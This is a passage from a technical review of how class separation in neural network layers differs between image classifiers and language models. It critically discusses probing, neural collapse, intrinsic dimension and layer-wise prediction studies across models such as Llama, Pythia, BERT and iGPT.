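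Pythia-70M also marked plural nouns with directions that had no effect on the verb. High probe accuracy for inflection therefore does not show that later layers use everything the probe detects.

### The law of next-token prediction

BERT's visible and hidden words require two different inputs. In a decoder, a researcher can keep the vectors fixed and change only their labels. He and Su did this by treating each token's number in the vocabulary as a quantity to estimate. For every layer, they fitted a linear regression from the vectors to the number of the next token, and computed the prediction residual:

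PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)².

Here x is the number of the next token, x̂ is the regression's estimate and x̄ is the average of all the x values. A residual of 1 is no better than always guessing the average, and a residual of 0 is a perfect fit. The proposed law is that each layer multiplies the residual by about the same factor ρ:

PR<sub>ℓ</sub> ≈ ρ<sup>ℓ−1</sup> PR<sub>1</sub>.

The count starts at layer 1 because the embedding layer has no information about context. The models ranged from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, to several with 13 or 14 billion. They included GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral, Microsoft's phi models, and two families that aren't transformers, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the logarithm of the residual correlated with the layer number at about −0.98 or stronger.

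He and Su then used the same vectors from four of these models to estimate the numbers of other tokens. The residuals for the current and previous tokens rose with depth, while those for the next two tokens fell. This is the most direct evidence that one model can lose and gain separation at the same time, since only the labels differ.

The law emerges through training. In an untrained Pythia 1B, the residual could rise with depth, and the straight line appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to predict masked words, followed the law noisily for those words but didn't follow it for next words. T5, which learns to restore missing stretches of text, didn't follow the law even on that task.

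The evidence for a constant factor is weaker than the correlations suggest. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so after eleven steps the residual is 93% of its value in the first layer. Over such a small range, shrinking by a constant factor can't be distinguished from shrinking by a constant amount, because a straight line between the same endpoints stays within 0.1% of the curve. The small change also suggests that the residual misses most of what GPT-1's layers contribute to prediction. He and Su conclude from the law that a model reaches half of its overall ability to predict the next token at its middle layer, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this measure.

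The choice of data also favoured the law. He and Su had eight collections of text and, for each model, reported the one with the strongest correlation. With RedPajama, one of the other collections, the residual still declined in the four models they tested, but the law was unclear. They also scored each regression on the same positions they used to fit it. For Llama 2 13B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, they used 100 texts of at most 512 tokens. In a sample of that size, a regression on 5,120 random numbers per position would explain at least a tenth of the variation. Scoring on the fitted positions lowers the residual in every layer and is unlikely to cause the decline, but it makes the residual a poor estimate of how well a layer would do on new text.

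### What the token numbers measure

A token's number is only a label, but regression treats it as a quantity. Suppose "is" has number 300, "on" has 301 and "patient" has 20,000. If the next word is "is", an estimate of 301 gives a very small error and an estimate of 20,000 gives a very large one, even though both numbers correspond to the wrong word.

The numbers have some meaning. Most of these models use byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. More common pieces of text therefore tend to get lower numbers. A layer could lower the residual considerably just by distinguishing positions before a common word from positions before a rare one, without separating "is" from "on".

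He and Su tested the role of the token numbering by shuffling the vocabulary. The residual still tended to decline with depth, but it followed the law less clearly. This result supports the claim that later layers hold more usable information about the next word, but undermines the claim that every layer adds an equal share. He and Su agree that the order of the token numbers is critical to the law and leave explaining why to future work.

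How the classes are numbered wouldn't matter if every next-word class had shrunk to a single point and there were enough dimensions. For example, a linear map can assign any numbers to 1,000 points in general position in 999 dimensions. But with tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, a linear map can fit some numberings much better than others.

Separation fuzziness, the measure behind the law for image classifiers, doesn't depend on numbering. He and Su computed it for GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B Instruct, RWKV-Raven 14B and Mamba 2.8B. It declined with depth but followed no clear law. They suggest two reasons: the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, and similar or even identical contexts can lead to different next words.

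Rare words may add a third difficulty. A token that appears only once in the sample forms a class with no internal scatter, so it looks perfectly compact in every layer. A sample of a hundred texts contains many such tokens. Repeating the measurement with only tokens that occur at least, say, 50 times would show how much the rare ones distort the curve.

### Where the change happens

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) locates the shift from the word read to the word predicted. It decodes each layer's vector directly into a word, then counts how often the result is the word just read and how often it is the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, the shift comes at around layer 17 of 26. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B shift in a similar way at other depths.

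*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports a large change much earlier, in the first layer. Linear maps fitted to many vectors show a sharp rotation there, from the orientation of the input embeddings towards that of the output. This is consistent with an older hypothesis that the first layer makes a rough guess at the next word from the current word alone, such as "States" after "United".

These results are compatible because they use different criteria. Direct decoding counts the next word only when it scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary, including the word just read. A rough guess could influence the vector from layer 1 but not rank first until layer 17. An early rotation also doesn't have to reduce separation by the word read. If the first layer turns every "United" into the same guess, the occurrences of "United" still lie close together, but in a different part of the space.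 The layer where a vector starts to resemble a prediction therefore may not be the layer where the input-word classes begin to mix.

### Why next-word classes can't fully collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, studied how far neural collapse can occur when the classes are next words. In neural collapse, each class shrinks to its mean, and the means are evenly spaced. They trained 230 small decoders on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Next-word prediction on this text meets none of the conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse.

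There are too many classes for their means to be evenly spaced, which would require at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. TinyStories contains 29,233 different tokens, while the widest model has 1,024 dimensions, enough for 1,025 classes.

The classes are also very unequal in size. A token appears about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Training usually goes through the data only a few times, and language models never get close to predicting every word correctly.

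The most fundamental obstacle is that the same context can have different continuations. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. If these four words open the text, a decoder always produces the same vector after "time", because the vector depends only on the words so far. Identical vectors then belong to different classes, and they cannot all equal their class means unless those means coincide.

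In an image classifier, a bigger lead for the correct class always lowers the training loss, which pushes the images in each class towards their class mean. In a language model, this pressure stops early wherever the next word is ambiguous. Suppose for simplicity that only one token other than the comma can follow "Once upon a time". The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the comma's score leads by ln 3, or about 1.1, because this gives the comma a probability of three quarters, matching how often it follows the phrase. A larger lead would increase the loss.

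### What improves as models grow

Collapse is therefore impossible, but models can still move towards it. Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, varying the width from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, the depth from 1 to 12 layers and the training from 1 to 10 passes through the data.

| Property of neural collapse | Change with larger models and longer training |
|---|---|
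| Each class shrinks towards its mean | Improved, more with width than with depth |
| Class means have equal length | Improved |
| Class means have equal angles between them | Average overlap fell to about 0.001, but became less even across pairs |
| Classifier weights point towards class means | No consistent improvement |
| The answer is the class with the nearest mean | Agreement increased |

The models with better values for most of these properties also predicted unseen text better. Since directions can't be equally far apart with this many classes, Wu and Papyan also measured how uniformly the class means spread over a sphere. This uniformity improved more consistently than the angles did.

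The result for shrinking classes needs some caution because the measure depends on scale. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are hard to distinguish. Doubling every activation would therefore cut their measure to a quarter without changing the arrangement of the classes. They also report that class means get longer in wider models and with more training, so larger vectors may account for some of the improvement.

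To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, they compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest class mean and the uniform spread of the means each accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss. The shrinking of classes accounted for 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485. They tested seven properties, so the result for shrinking could easily be chance, but the other two are much too strong for that. All the copies were small and trained for only one pass through the data, so the relationship between collapse and loss may not hold in large models.

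These measurements cover only the last layer. They show how closely a decoder's final vectors can cluster by next word, but not how that clustering develops across earlier layers, which Wu and Papyan leave to future work.

The uneven overlaps probably reflect the language itself. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), training favours an arrangement of vectors that depends on which words can follow which contexts. This information can be written as a table with a row for every context, a column for every word, and a mark wherever the word occurs after the context. Singular value decomposition extracts the main patterns in this table, which determine the vectors of both words and contexts. Two words that can follow nearly all the same contexts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", would have similar vectors, and so would the contexts that precede them. The paper also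 reports that these patterns correspond to concepts. A model that learns only to predict the next word may therefore group texts by meaning, but in doing so keep some next-word classes close together.

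## Separation by topic, meaning and answer

Content classes, which group whole texts, have no typical pattern of separation across a language model's layers, unlike input-word and predicted-word classes. Linear probes for scientific topics work best towards the last layers. A distance measure separates sentence constructions best a third of the way through BERT. Exam questions can group by subject in the first few layers and by answer in the later ones. Some of this variation is real, but much of it probably comes from the choice of measure, prompt and pooling.

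### Scientific topics

The best evidence for class separation rising towards the last layers comes from Saglam and colleagues, who ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 decoders, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine to the last token's vectors at every layer. Average accuracy generally rose with depth and ended close to 100%. Most pairs became perfectly separable, usually with the exception of computer science and electrical engineering.

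In the Mistral and Gemma models, accuracy went up and down in a sawtooth as it rose. Gemma 2 alternates between global layers, which attend to the whole text, and local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens. The team suggests that the local layers temporarily mix the topics. For Mistral, their possible explanation is grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. That is doubtful, because Llama 3 also uses grouped-query attention and they report no sawtooth there. They acknowledge that the evidence can't establish the cause.

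Larger models in each family separated the topics better. Saglam and colleagues think longer vectors are better suited to complex meaning. The extra dimensions alone could also explain the result, because any set of labels, even a random one, gets easier to separate as dimensions increase. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, while the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Repeating the test with shuffled topic labels would show how much of the advantage comes from dimension count alone. This doesn't affect the trend with depth, because all the layers of a model have the same width.

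Topics also have their own vocabulary, so a probe might only be detecting words such as "theorem" or "protein". To check, the team masked words in the abstracts, rarest first, and repeated the test on the final layers of two models. Computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable at 10% masking. The other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50% or 60%, so their separation doesn't depend on rare technical terms. But fields also differ in how often they use common words, so the right comparison would be a classifier that only counts the remaining words. The test also didn't cover earlier layers, where vocabulary may matter more.

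A probe could also separate the fields by text length if one field tends to have shorter abstracts. The abstracts ranged from 20 tokens to a cap of 750. Matching lengths across fields would rule this out.

### How easily format separates texts

Saglam and colleagues also gave chat models the same questions with and without a 15-token instruction to reason step by step. The probes separated the two versions more consistently than they separated the scientific fields, and they reached 100% accuracy sooner. Two classes may therefore look well separated, whatever their content, if their prompts differ even slightly in wording.

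Kisako and colleagues tried to rule out such effects in their comparison of language and arithmetic. They wrote some of the equations in words, added ordinary questions with numerical answers, and ended most texts with a question mark so that the last token was usually the same. The probes still separated language from arithmetic perfectly, but they also perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words. Since a change of notation is enough for 100% accuracy, the same accuracy for arithmetic and prose is weak evidence that the model processes arithmetic differently. The matching question marks don't help much either, because a single layer of attention can bring in information from the text before them.

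Kisako and colleagues then applied the language–arithmetic probe to school mathematics word problems. The probe labelled them all as language in every layer, although solving them takes arithmetic. The team concludes that the models have many arithmetic regions, one for each task format. The probe may instead have learned only to tell bare equations from everything else.

### Peaks before the last layer

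Sentence constructions have less to do with vocabulary than topics do. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, took 800 sentences from English fiction, 200 for each of four constructions:

- resultative: "She painted the wall red";
- caused motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage";
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book";
- way: "He fought his way to the top".

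The GDV of the classification token, which BERT places at the start of each text, reached a minimum of about −0.072 at layer 4 of 12, then rose slightly and levelled off. Probe accuracy, by contrast, was near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, rose above 90% at layer 2 and stayed there through the last layer.

The peak at layer 4 is small and easily changed. With four equal classes, the GDV can go as low as −0.82, so −0.072 is less than a tenth of the possible range. Schilling and colleagues changed GDVs by up to 0.1 just by applying random linear maps, which almost always preserve every flat boundary. The slight weakening after layer 4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information about the construction is lost, and the probes show no sign of a loss.

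Using only fiction removes genre differences, but some vocabulary differences remain. Every way sentence contains the word "way", which may be why this class formed the tightest cluster. Liu and Wu instead take the cluster as evidence that BERT has learned a distinctive grammatical pattern. Testing sentences that use "way" in other constructions, such as "He asked her the way", would help decide between these explanations. The chance-level result at layer 1 is also odd, because it holds even for the verb's own vector. Verbs like "give" and "tell" are typical of ditransitives, so a probe should do better than chance even at that layer.

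Separation by emotion declines less clearly in the later layers. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments. They averaged the vectors over all tokens and fitted a probe to each pair of emotions. Average accuracy generally rose towards the middle layers and dropped slightly in the last ones. Separation peaked at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma, but well past the middle in Mistral, at layer 27 of 32. Gemma's accuracy varied little, staying above 90% in every layer, while Mistral's ranged from about 55% to 89%.

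The probes used only comments that the model had classified correctly, about 19% of all comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. These are presumably the easy cases, such as a grateful comment that contains "thanks", and a probe can pick up such words in the first layer. That would explain why probe accuracy is high at every layer of Gemma, but it makes the low accuracy in Mistral's early layers harder to explain. One possible reason is that the probes penalise large weights, which puts layers with small activations at a disadvantage.

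Saglam and colleagues tested the same two models and found that topics became more separable towards the last layers. The classes, prompts and pooling differ between the two experiments, and the difference in pooling alone could produce the late drop. In the last layers, the vector at each position mostly encodes a prediction of the next word, so an average over the text may lose information about the emotion. The last token, where the model predicts the name of the emotion, could still hold that information. Applying both kinds of pooling to the same activations would show whether pooling explains the drop.

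Describing a profile by a single peak may be too simple. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) measured separation for seven concepts, including certainty, negation and sentiment, in 35 models, and the curves often had several peaks. Henry sets no minimum peak size, so some of the smaller peaks are probably noise. The second version of the paper also retracts some claims from the first. But if two peaks are nearly equal in height, a small change in the data could change which one is higher and turn an "early" profile into a "late" one.

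### Idioms in two small models

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", with 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy rose to 97.5% in the last few layers, and the distance between the two class means was also greatest at the end. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the last layer, while the distance between the means grew until layer 25, then dropped sharply at the output.

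The distance is hard to interpret because it isn't divided by the scatter within each class, so it also grows when the activations get larger.

The accuracy has a different weakness because the probe used only 15 coordinates per layer, those that contributed most to the main directions of variation. These may not be the coordinates that distinguish idioms. The selected coordinates also varied much more between layers in Gemma than in Llama. The fall to chance may therefore mean only that the relevant information was outside those 15. With 40 sentences, an accuracy of 85% also has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

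Gemma's 85% at the input must come from which words the sentences contain and how many there are, because an average of input embeddings contains no context. For example, "The dog is outside" has a subject and "bite the bullet" doesn't, so a probe could learn to separate them by that difference without any information about idiomatic meaning. Pairs such as "He kicked the bucket over" and "He kicked the bucket" would be a much better test.

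### Subjects early, answers late

An exam question belongs to two content classes, one for its subject and one for its correct answer. In their 2024 work on language models, Doimo and colleagues followed both through the layers, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They first looked for clusters without using any labels, then compared the clusters with the labels by means of the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index counts pairs of questions that share both a cluster and a label:

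ARI = (pairs found − pairs expected by chance) / (maximum − pairs expected by chance).

It is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match perfectly. The table gives approximate peak values for subjects and typical values in the later layers for answers. "Five examples" means that the prompt contained five solved questions from the same subject. The fine-tuned models were trained further on labelled questions and saw no solved examples in the prompt.

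| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, five examples | Answer, five examples | Answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

With five examples, the subject groups were clearest very early, at layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at that layer of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject.

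The solved questions that each subject's prompts share may explain part of this. The peak also moved to earlier layers as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if the model were partly matching repeated text. Repeated text can't explain why clusters for related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, lay near each other, since different subjects had different examples, but shared vocabulary could. Prompts without examples avoid the problem of repeated text, and on those prompts the more accurate models grouped the subjects better.

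About halfway through Llama 3 8B, the number of clusters fell from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20, and the clusters matched the subjects less closely. In the fine-tuned models, groups for the answers A, B, C and D then appeared. The ARI scores for these groups are close to the highest one could expect, although they look low. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B answered 65% of questions correctly. If it grouped the questions perfectly by its own answers, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the other letters, its ARI for the correct answers would be only about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.51 for the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, which was right 78.5% of the time.

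With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered about as well as after fine-tuning but formed almost no answer groups. Its last layer must still separate the answers to some extent, because the answer letter is picked by applying a linear map to that layer's output. Doimo and colleagues point out that vectors can lie on the correct side of a boundary without forming clusters. Clusters form when the margin is larger, which a correct answer doesn't require.

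The next token may explain why scientific topics became more separable in the last layers while exam subjects did not. After an exam question, the next token is an answer letter, which doesn't depend on the subject, whereas the continuation of an abstract still depends on its field. The measures also differ, since a probe can use a few directions that barely affect clustering. A linear probe for subject in the late layers would show whether the information disappears there or only stops forming clusters.

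### The peak in intrinsic dimension

The change from subjects to answers comes close to a peak in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which points vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to r<sup>d</sup>. If r<sub>k</sub> is the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour, then

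d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r<sub>2k</sub> / r<sub>k</sub>).

If the distance has to grow by 41% to take in twice as many neighbours, the dimension is about 2, and if it has to grow by only 5%, the dimension is about 14. The full method fits the dimension d to the ratios for all points at once.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors for short texts in five decoders, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. In four of the models it had a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. The peak roughly marked the point where probes for grammar and meaning, and classifiers for favourable film reviews and toxic comments, improved from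 poor to fair.

This study controls for vocabulary and length better than most work on content classes. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection of texts, which preserves word frequencies, the dimension stayed low in every layer. It also had no peak in untrained models. The texts were 20 tokens long, and repeating the analysis with 128-token texts gave very similar results in the two models they checked.

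Intrinsic dimension is calculated without labels, so a high value does not show that classes are separated. In Llama 3 8B, Doimo and colleagues measured a rise from 2.5 after the first attention step to about 14 near layer 16. The peak was 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The subject groups were clearest at layer 4, long before the peak. The peak therefore seems to mark a change in what the layers organise, and is a poor guide to where any particular class is best separated. Density estimates also become unreliable above roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, so the clusters are least certain near the peak.

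### Separable before the model can name the answer

To classify a text, a model needs more than separable classes. It also has to turn the difference between them into the right word. If the possible answers A and B have the output vectors E<sub>A</sub> and E<sub>B</sub>, the final linear map prefers A to B when

(E<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>B</sub>) · h > 0,

where h is the last token's vector. Suppose favourable reviews have vectors (x, 1) and unfavourable ones (x, −1), with x varying at random between −5 and 5. The second coordinate separates them perfectly. But if E<sub>A</sub> and E<sub>B</sub> differ only in the first coordinate, the model's choice depends on x and is no better than a guess.

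Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, call the missing property alignment. They prove that a model's accuracy on two labels can't exceed that of the best flat boundary through the origin. The model's accuracy reaches this limit if that boundary is at right angles to E<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>B</sub>, the classes are on the matching sides, and no other word scores higher than both labels.

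The team measured separability and alignment in seven models on six datasets, with tasks including classifying sentiment, classifying question types and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. In Llama 2 70B, the accuracy of a fitted probe rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment increased sharply only after that. The tasks differ in how well single words predict the label, so averages over all six datasets can't show whether the early rise comes mostly from vocabulary.

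Removing the examples from the prompt hardly reduced separability but lowered the model's accuracy from about 81% to almost zero, far below what picking a label at random would achieve. Much of what the examples provide must therefore be the answer format, meaning which words count as answers. Going from 4 examples to 24 improved alignment further and left separability almost unchanged. When the team replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, alignment rose less and accuracy fell.

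They also got causal evidence for the two stages by switching off particular attention heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and attend to what followed them, so after "Answer:" they can retrieve the labels of the solved examples.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect on the vectors |
|---|---|---|
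| None | 81% | |
| Random heads | 79% | Negligible |
| Top 10% of previous-token heads | 33% | Much lower separability |
| Top 10% of induction heads | 2.5% | Much lower alignment, separability largely intact |

In the layers just after alignment began to rise, other variation partly hid the relevant difference. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of variation and directly applying the output map improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

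### Learning new classes from examples

Sentiment is a familiar distinction, so a model may need examples only to learn what to call it. Xiong and colleagues instead gave eight models labelled sentences from unfamiliar classes, which they derived from each model's own vectors. They chose a layer and a direction w, then labelled each sentence 1 if w · h was positive, where h is the sentence's vector at that layer, and 0 if not. Some of the directions were principal components. The sentences vary most along the first component and hardly differ along later ones, such as the 512th.

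The models learned classes based on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th components much better than those based on the 32nd, 128th and 512th, even after hundreds of examples. On the easier tasks, the classes in the final layer gained capacity and shrank in radius and dimension as the number of examples grew. On the hardest tasks, capacity stayed low and the few-shot signal-to-noise ratio stayed near zero. This contrast explains the strong correlations of accuracy with capacity (0.83) and dimension (−0.87).

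Yang and colleagues' theorem makes these correlations less surprising. The final layer is one linear map away from the answer, so a model can't be accurate unless the classes are separable there. The experiment also shows that the model can bring some distinctions into the final layer but not others. By construction, a flat boundary perfectly separates each class in the layer used to define it, even the classes that the model never learned. The examples therefore help the model carry an existing distinction through to the output, much as the examples in Yang and colleagues' prompts mainly improved alignment.

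All the tasks used the same labels and prompt format, so format can't explain why some were easier, but vocabulary and length might. The strongest directions of variation in a set of sentences could reflect simple properties such as length or punctuation, and that alone might make classes based on those directions easy for a model. Checking how each direction correlates with these properties would help test this.

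Even on the tasks they learned, the models didn't use all the available separation. Some simple linear learners, trained one example at a time on the models' final-layer vectors, predicted more labels correctly than the models did.

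## What accounts for the difference between the two kinds of network

Image classifiers trained on labels separate their classes best at the last layer, while language models often separate topics, emotions or exam subjects best at an earlier layer. The usual experiments differ in four ways at once: what the network learned to predict, what the experimenter counts as a class, how the network is built, and whether the data are pictures or text. Results from image models trained without labels help distinguish these factors, and suggest that the most important one is how closely what a network learned to predict matches the classes the experimenter measures.

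### Image models that never saw a label

iGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, works much like GPT-2. It shrinks each picture, assigns every pixel one of 512 colours, and learns to predict the next colour in the sequence. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, tested whether pictures of the same ImageNet class lie together in its layers. They took 300 training pictures from each of 300 classes, averaged the vectors over all positions, and computed neighbour agreement over the 30 nearest neighbours.

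Doimo and colleagues had used the same number of pictures and neighbours for ResNet-152, where agreement reached 72% near the output. In iGPT, agreement peaked about 40% of the way through the network and then fell. The peak was 15% in the small version (76 million parameters), 27% in the medium one and 35% in the large one (1.4 billion).

The two networks aren't perfectly matched, because ResNet-152 is convolutional and works on larger images. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which covers both networks, iGPT uses a lower resolution because of the memory that attention requires. The lower resolution could explain why iGPT's peak is lower, but it is a poor explanation for the fall after the peak, since every layer of iGPT works from the same low-resolution image.

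Valeriani and colleagues compare the network to an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In large iGPT, intrinsic dimension rises to about 32, then drops to a minimum of about 22 at the depth where class agreement is highest. The remaining layers turn this compressed version back into colours. For a picture of a goldfinch, they must predict the exact shade of the next pixel, and the species is useful only if it helps with that prediction.

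The last layers of both networks rearrange the data considerably, but ResNet-152's layers move pictures closer to others of their class, while iGPT's move them further away.

The same team found that agreement fell late in ESM-2, a family of protein models that fill in masked amino acids much as BERT fills in masked words. The classes were 288 superfamilies, groups of proteins that share an ancestor and a similar structure. The team didn't count neighbours from the same family, a narrower group, so close relatives couldn't inflate the score. Agreement rose from almost nothing to about 80% over roughly the first third of the layers, stayed there for most of the network, and dropped to 40% at the last hidden layer.

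### Is predicting in order the cause?

Skean and colleagues fitted probes for the ImageNet classes at every layer of five image transformers. Accuracy rose up to the last layer in four of them: a label-trained vision transformer, DINOv2, BEiT and MAE. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch, had its highest accuracy in the middle layers. They conclude that this middle-layer peak comes from autoregressive training (predicting each item from the ones before it) rather than from the difference between images and text.

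They support this with a measure of compression called prompt entropy. For the token vectors of one input, let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of their total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. Then

S = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>.

The entropy S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and ln 8, or about 2.1, if they spread equally over eight directions. The measure uses no labels. Entropy dips in the middle layers of AIM and Pythia, and the dip in Pythia deepens during training and is greater in larger models.

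Their results for language models don't fit this explanation well. On 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering, an earlier layer beat the last one in Pythia, BERT and Mamba, with average gains of 2% to 16%. BERT isn't autoregressive, and its entropy stays high throughout. Mamba is autoregressive, but its entropy curve is fairly flat. A middle layer can therefore do best without a dip in entropy.

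The table combines the two sets of results. Valeriani and colleagues measured iGPT and ESM-2, and Skean and colleagues the others.

| Model | Data | Training task | Where content classes separate best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Images | Predict the label | Last layer |
| DINOv2 | Images | Match a teacher's output for altered images | Last layer |
| BEiT | Images | Restore hidden patches | Last layer |
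| MAE | Images | Restore hidden patches | Last layer |
| AIM | Images | Predict the next patch | Middle |
| iGPT | Images | Predict the next colour | About 40% of the depth |
| ESM-2 | Proteins | Restore hidden amino acids | From about a third of the depth until shortly before the end |
| BERT | Text | Restore hidden words | Before the last layer |
| Pythia | Text | Predict the next word | Around the middle |
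| Mamba | Text | Predict the next word | Before the last layer |

Models that restore hidden parts of their input appear in both groups. MAE may peak late because it reconstructs images with a separate decoder, which researchers normally discard after training. Its "last layer" is then the end of the encoder, and the layers that would correspond to the second half of iGPT are missing from the curve. DINOv2 learns to match its teacher's output for altered pictures, which rewards information about content and doesn't require it to reproduce pixels.

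BEiT is harder to explain. It has no separate decoder, so its last layers should still have to shift towards local detail, even though it predicts codes for whole patches rather than raw pixels. Microsoft released BEiT both with and without further training on ImageNet labels, and only the version without it isolates the effect of the pretraining objective. Repeating the analysis on that version would be an easy way to find out whether BEiT is a real exception.

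Fine-tuning is more direct evidence, since it changes the objective but keeps the data and architecture. After fine-tuning to tag parts of speech, BERT separated them better towards its last layers instead of worse. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on exam questions produced representations grouped by answer in its late layers.

### The same network under different labels

The choice of classes can reverse the trend in class separation across layers of the same network. He and Su showed this in decoders for classes defined by the current word and by the next word. Mahaut and Baroni found a similar reversal in image networks trained on labels, between classes based on colour or texture and classes based on meaning.

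iGPT would allow the same test on images without labels. Each position has a next colour, which corresponds to the predicted-word class in a language model. If late layers turn towards the training target, separation by next colour should keep rising after separation by ImageNet class has started to fall. The test would also avoid one obstacle to neural collapse in language models, that there are too many words for their class means to be evenly spaced. Small iGPT has vectors of 512 numbers, enough for 513 evenly spaced means, and only 512 colours. The next colour is still often uncertain, so the classes couldn't collapse completely.

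The training objective and the definition of the classes are therefore hard to treat as separate causes, because changing either the training target or the measured label can make the two match.

### How much depends on the architecture

Architecture is unlikely to determine whether separation of content classes peaks early or late. A vision transformer and AIM consist of the same basic blocks, but their class separation peaks at different layers. A vision transformer and a ResNet have little in common apart from residual connections, yet both separate ImageNet classes best at the end. Mamba has no attention, but like Pythia, it separates classes best before the last layer.

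Residual connections contribute to the dip in entropy. When Skean and colleagues measured each step within a block, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network were only mildly compressed, and the marked drop came after the block added them to the residual stream. But the vision transformer has residual connections too and shows no dip, so they can't cause the dip on their own.

Architecture may matter more for how well a measure works. Before attention, a transformer usually normalises the vector at each position and multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight:

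y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> · (x<sub>i</sub> − m) / s + b<sub>i</sub>,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. (Llama models skip the mean and the offset b<sub>i</sub>.) If w<sub>i</sub> is close to zero, the next step receives almost nothing from coordinate i. Robinson, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers*, found that about 45% of the coordinates in early layers of ViT-CLIP, a vision transformer, had near-zero weights. In Llama 2 the figure was about 97%. A version with 4,096 coordinates would then have only about 120 that count.

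Plain distance in the residual stream counts every coordinate equally, including those that the next step multiplies by a small weight. This could hide class structure in a language model more than in an image model. But the matrix that follows can offset a small weight by multiplying the same coordinate by a large number. A better check would multiply the weights by the matrix before counting.

### What is left for the data to explain

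AIM and iGPT show that a middle peak doesn't require text, but the data could still affect the shape of the curve. Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in intrinsic dimension in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, compared with two in large iGPT. Sentences in Llama 2 grouped best by sentiment at the first minimum between the peaks, as pictures did by class in iGPT. GPT-2 XL had no second peak on similar data, so profiles differ even among text decoders.

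Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) make a stronger claim for language in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, where they report geometric properties, and changes in them across layers, that are "unique to language models". They applied the theory behind the few-shot signal-to-noise ratio, which earlier work had used on vision networks, to the layers of Llama 3 8B. They also confirmed that the theory applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors.

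This is good evidence that one theory can describe both kinds of network, but weaker evidence that language itself causes the peculiarities. Llama 3 differs from an ordinary image classifier in its training task as well as its data, so a property that only Llama 3 has could come from either. Applying the same theory to AIM or iGPT, which learn to predict the next part of an image, would help separate the two, since any property that also appeared there would come from next-item prediction rather than language.

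### Image classifiers and language models in one study

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (September 2026) examined both kinds of network to see whether samples of the same concept have similar representations, and whether related concepts lie closer together than unrelated ones.

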